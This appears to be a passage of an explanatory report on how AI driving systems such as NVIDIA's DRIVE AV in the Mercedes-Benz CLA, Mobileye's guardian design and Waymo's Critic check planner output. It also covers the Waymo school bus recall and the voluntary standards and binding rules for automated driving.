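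### Which model drives the Mercedes-Benz CLA

NVIDIA describes its DRIVE AV software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA as two systems running in parallel. An end-to-end AI stack does the main driving, and a "classical" stack adds redundancy and safety limits. A classical stack typically has separate programs for perception, prediction and planning. The driving feature, MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO, is a Level 2 system that follows a navigation route through city traffic.

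At the CES trade show in January 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented Alpamayo as the model behind this project. He said a Mercedes-Benz with Alpamayo would be on the road in the first quarter, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026). In October, Fakti.bg's *Mercedes launches MB.Drive Assist Pro in Germany* listed the "Alpamayo Stack" among the system's software.

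Other evidence suggests that the car does not run the Alpamayo models that researchers can download. NVIDIA's announcement of the CLA software mentions only "deep learning models". The Week's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang launches Alpamayo, new AI platform for self‑driving cars* (2026) reports that NVIDIA intended Alpamayo to be a teacher model in the cloud and smaller versions to eventually run in cars. The latest version, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion parameters, which take up 68 GB at two bytes each. NVIDIA presents it as a teacher for compact models that would run on its Thor car computer.

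The CLA seems to have an older chip. Mercedes-Benz's *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO* gives the computer's speed as up to 254 trillion operations per second, which matches NVIDIA's Orin chip and is about a quarter of Thor's rating. The car therefore probably runs a smaller model, perhaps one trained with Alpamayo's help. None of these accounts gives the model's size or version. The CLA may not have the mismatches between text and trajectory that Yu and colleagues measured in Alpamayo 1.5, and its model may not write explanations.

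The same feature is already on sale in China, where Mercedes-Benz developed it with the Chinese company Momenta. NVIDIA's description of the two stacks does not apply to those cars.

### How the car chooses between two stacks

NVIDIA and its executives have described the choice in at least three ways. According to TechInformed, Huang said a "policy and safety evaluator" returns to the simpler stack when the system is not very confident. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) reports a demonstration by Sarah Tariq, who heads NVIDIA's driving software. In that account, the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the AI's. A diagram in an NVIDIA product brief (2025) shows a "Validated E2E Plan" and a "Fallback Plan" as alternatives, next to labels for safety guardrails and for anomalies and uncertainty.

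One design could combine all of these, but each would handle a bad plan differently. The table shows what each would do in the running example, in which the model proposes to hold speed behind a slower car.

| Way of choosing | Likely verdict on "hold speed" | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Switch when the model's confidence is low | Accept, because following a car is a familiar situation | Misses confident mistakes |
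| Pick the path with the best score for safety and comfort | Depends on the weights, since holding speed is perfectly comfortable | Comfort may outweigh a distant danger |
| Validate the plan against a fixed distance rule such as RSS | Reject, because the gap is too short | Needs correct positions and speeds |

NVIDIA's descriptions give no confidence threshold, scoring formula or distance rule, so outsiders cannot predict the result of the CLA's check. They also do not specify whether anything checks the classical stack's plan before the car follows it.

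A later NVIDIA post on Halos OS, its safety software for robotaxis, describes the guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking and collision warning. Emergency braking normally responds to the car's current motion, so it acts late. In the running example, it would not yet intervene because the collision is still eight seconds away.

Both stacks also run on a single Orin chip, according to RoboHorizon. Nesti and colleagues showed that software can separate two controllers on one chip, but a failure of the whole chip would still stop both. This is less serious with a driver at the wheel than in a robotaxi. eeNews Europe reports that Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA plan the same side-by-side design for a Level 4 S-Class, where a driver could not be relied on.

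### Certificates, crash ratings and test drives

Huang claimed at CES that "every single line of code, the chip, the system" was safety certified. NVIDIA's safety report lists narrower certificates. The inspection company TÜV SÜD certified the operating system DriveOS 6.0 to ASIL D, the strictest level of the standard ISO 26262. It found that the Orin chip met ASIL D for systematic faults, such as design errors, and the lower ASIL B for random hardware faults. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, so it doesn't cover a bad driving plan executed by a chip that is working correctly.

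Kani, who heads NVIDIA's automotive business, also cites the CLA's Euro NCAP result in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety*. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, named the car its best performer of 2025. The rating is independent and covers emergency braking, lane keeping and speed assistance as well as crash protection. The tests do not measure how often an evaluator picks the wrong stack in city traffic.

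Drivers outside China had little experience with MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO by December 2026. Mercedes-Benz plans to launch it in Germany and the US in the first half of 2027. Selected owners in California get early access in December 2026, according to Bierenkoven's *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*. Selected customers in Stuttgart and Munich get access at the end of 2026, according to dpa-AFX's *Mercedes-Benz Introduces MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO To Make City Driving Easier From 2027* (2026).

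Journalists drove the system in San Francisco in November. In Jalopnik's *Mercedes-Benz's Point-To-Point Assisted Driving System Is Tomorrow's Co-Pilot In Training*, the reviewer, whose trip Mercedes-Benz paid for, intervened twice in about an hour. The car tried to use the oncoming lane to pass a stopped bus without enough room to return to its own lane before a junction. Later it stopped in the middle of the street for a nonexistent stop sign. In Engadget's *Hands-on (and off) with Mercedes-Benz's upcoming MB.Drive Assist Pro system*, the reviewer grabbed the wheel when a larger Mercedes-Benz using the related motorway feature began to change lanes into the path of a fast-approaching car.

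The three incidents show that the driver was still a necessary part of the fallback, but they don't establish which component failed. The bus and the lane change look like missed detections, and the imaginary stop sign looks like a false alarm that could have come from either stack. Because the reviewers took over, it is unclear whether the classical stack would have braked a moment later. The Engadget reviewer believed that the car had not detected the approaching vehicle. If so, a checker with the same object list would have accepted the lane change.

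### Mobileye's three-part design

Mobileye, the company that introduced RSS, has published a design called Primary-Guardian-Fallback. The primary and fallback systems each produce their own answer to a question such as where the lane runs. The guardian checks whether the primary's answer is correct. If the check passes, the car uses that answer, and otherwise it uses the fallback's.

The design gives a correct answer as long as no more than one of the three parts is wrong. For example, if the guardian wrongly rejects a good answer, the fallback still supplies another good one. Suppose each part is wrong once in 1,000 decisions and their errors are unrelated. A given pair is then wrong together once in a million decisions. There are three pairs, so the design fails about three times in a million decisions.

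That calculation holds only if the errors are unrelated, and the joint failures of Mosaic's two planners are a reason to doubt that they are. A guardian adds little protection if it misreads the same worn lane markings as the primary. Mobileye's argument is mathematical and includes no error rates measured on the road.

### Why crash rates do not measure the checker

Neither Waymo's two posts nor NVIDIA's safety report gives the number of plans that the checker rejects, the share of those rejections that were necessary, or the number of unsafe plans it accepts. NVIDIA's product brief lists more than 22,000 "platform safety monitors", but monitors of a chip's temperature or memory would also fit that description, so we can't tell from the count how many, if any, test trajectories.

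Waymo reports that its fleet has over ten times fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers have, based on well over 100 million miles without a driver. The figure covers the entire service, including the sensors, the maps, the planner, the checker and the choice of where to operate. A fleet can reach the same crash rate with a good checker or a poor one, as in this invented example, where every accepted unsafe plan causes a crash.

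| Per million miles | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe plans proposed | 100 | 2 |
| Share the checker catches | 99% | 50% |
| Crashes | 1 | 1 |

Fleet B has the better planner, but its checker misses half of the unsafe plans. If a software update made both fleets' planners worse but left the checkers unchanged, Fleet B's crash rate would rise much faster than Fleet A's. Anyone who judged the two checkers by crashes before the update would rate them as equal.

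A company could separate the two by replaying its recorded drives in simulation with the checker switched off, as Le Large and colleagues did for Mosaic. Waymo has the tools for this. In its simulator, other traffic reacts to the robotaxi, and a program called the Critic checks for bad driving both in simulation and in millions of miles of road driving a week. Waymo introduced the Critic so that the driving software would not evaluate its own driving. However, the driving software, the simulator and the Critic all derive from the same foundation model and may share blind spots, so outside annotators would have to label at least a sample of the plans.

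### The school bus recall

In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation after a Waymo robotaxi in Atlanta drove around the front of a stopped school bus. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo said the car could not see the lights or the stop arm from its position. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 similar incidents that school year, including some after Waymo had updated its software. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles.

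Passing a stopped school bus is illegal in every US state, and Waymo says its validation layer checks for compliance with traffic laws, among other things. Waymo first described the layer publicly in the same month as the recall, so the layer was probably running in these cars. However, the recall covers the automated driving software as a whole and does not attribute the fault to the layer.

If the car's sensors did not detect the stop arm, a checker using the same data had no basis for rejecting the plan. The checker may instead have had the data but lacked a correct rule for school buses. It may also have caught many other such plans, which would not appear in a count of violations. The incidents show that the cars repeatedly carried out illegal plans despite whatever checks were active. They do not show what share of illegal plans the checks missed, because nobody outside Waymo knows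 how many the software proposed.

### What the voluntary standards ask for

Engineering standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them. ISO 26262 covers faults in electronics and software. As NVIDIA's safety report summarizes it, a Level 2 system must detect a failure and return control to the driver, while a Level 3 or 4 system must keep operating safely until it reaches a "minimal-risk condition", such as a standstill in a suitable place. A warning and a gentle handover may therefore be enough as a fallback at Level 2, but a driverless car needs sensors, steering and brakes that still work after the main system has failed.

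ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, which is closer to the problem of a large model that works as designed and still proposes a bad plan. Developers following the standard must show that shortcomings in the intended function, and foreseeable misuse, do not create unreasonable risk. NVIDIA gives the example of a pedestrian whom the perception software fails to detect. Developers must show that such failures are rare enough, and continue to watch for new hazards once the vehicles are in use. They may include a runtime checker among their measures, but the standard does not prescribe a particular design.

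UL 4600 applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision. It calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe. A company that relied on a checker would have to support its claims about the checker, including the claim that the checker and the planner do not fail together. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts the two ISO standards to systems that contain AI. It covers training data and safeguards around learned components, such as monitoring and redundancy. ISO can issue a PAS, or "publicly available specification", faster than a full standard.

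IEEE 2846, which lists the assumptions a safety model must make about other traffic, is also voluntary. None of these documents sets a maximum rate of missed detections for a checker.

### Binding rules in Europe, the US and China

The UN's vehicle regulations bind manufacturers in the countries that apply them, which include the members of the EU but not the US or China. Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers Level 2 systems like the one in the CLA. The car must monitor whether the driver is paying attention, warn a driver who is not, and bring itself to a stop if the driver still doesn't respond. The manufacturer must also report safety-critical events to the approval authority.

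Regulation No. 157 covers Level 3 driving on motorways and similar roads, and it contains actual formulas. When another car cuts in at a speed v lower than the ego vehicle's, the ego vehicle must avoid a collision if the TTC at that moment is longer than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

The first term is the TTC needed to remove the speed difference by braking at 6 m/s², and the 0.35 seconds allows for the delay before braking. With a difference of 5 m/s, the limit is 0.77 seconds, or a gap of 3.8 m. The test measures the behavior of the whole car, so a manufacturer can pass it with a separate checker or with a planner that brakes correctly by itself.

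The same regulation has two kinds of fallback. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre after ten seconds at the earliest and aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s². At 20 m/s, it would travel at least 200 m before braking and another 50 m before stopping, which is far too slow if the plan leads into a stationary lorry. For an imminent collision, the regulation requires an emergency manoeuvre, with full braking if necessary. A recorder in the car must log when either manoeuvre starts, so manufacturers have a record of some fallbacks, but the regulation does not require them to publish it.

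EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets the rules for approving fully automated vehicles. It requires the vehicle to recognise failures and the limits of its operating conditions, and to reach a minimal-risk condition without a driver. As adopted in 2022, it applies to vehicles produced in small series. The EU's AI Act largely exempts cars from its direct duties for high-risk systems and leaves such requirements to future vehicle legislation.

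A broader UN regulation for automated driving was due for a vote in June 2026. The draft would require a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring of vehicles in use. New UN regulations enter into force at least six months after notification, so this one could not take effect before the very end of 2026.

In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and at the start of 2026 none of those standards included a test of an automated driving system's plans. NHTSA acts mainly after the fact. It requires companies to report certain crashes that involve driver-assistance or automated systems, and it can press for a recall if it finds a safety defect, as in the school bus case. The crash reports describe the collision and the vehicle, but companies do not have to state in them whether a checker had accepted the plan.

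China's general requirements for automated driving systems, GB/T 44721, are a recommended standard, as the prefix GB/T indicates. Mandatory standards have the prefix GB. In September 2025, the industry ministry published a draft of a mandatory standard for Level 2 systems, with a proposed start in 2027. It covers driver monitoring and the car's response when the driver does not react. For Level 3, the ministry has approved individual models for limited areas. In December 2025, it approved one model from Changan and one from Arcfox for certain roads in Chongqing and Beijing.
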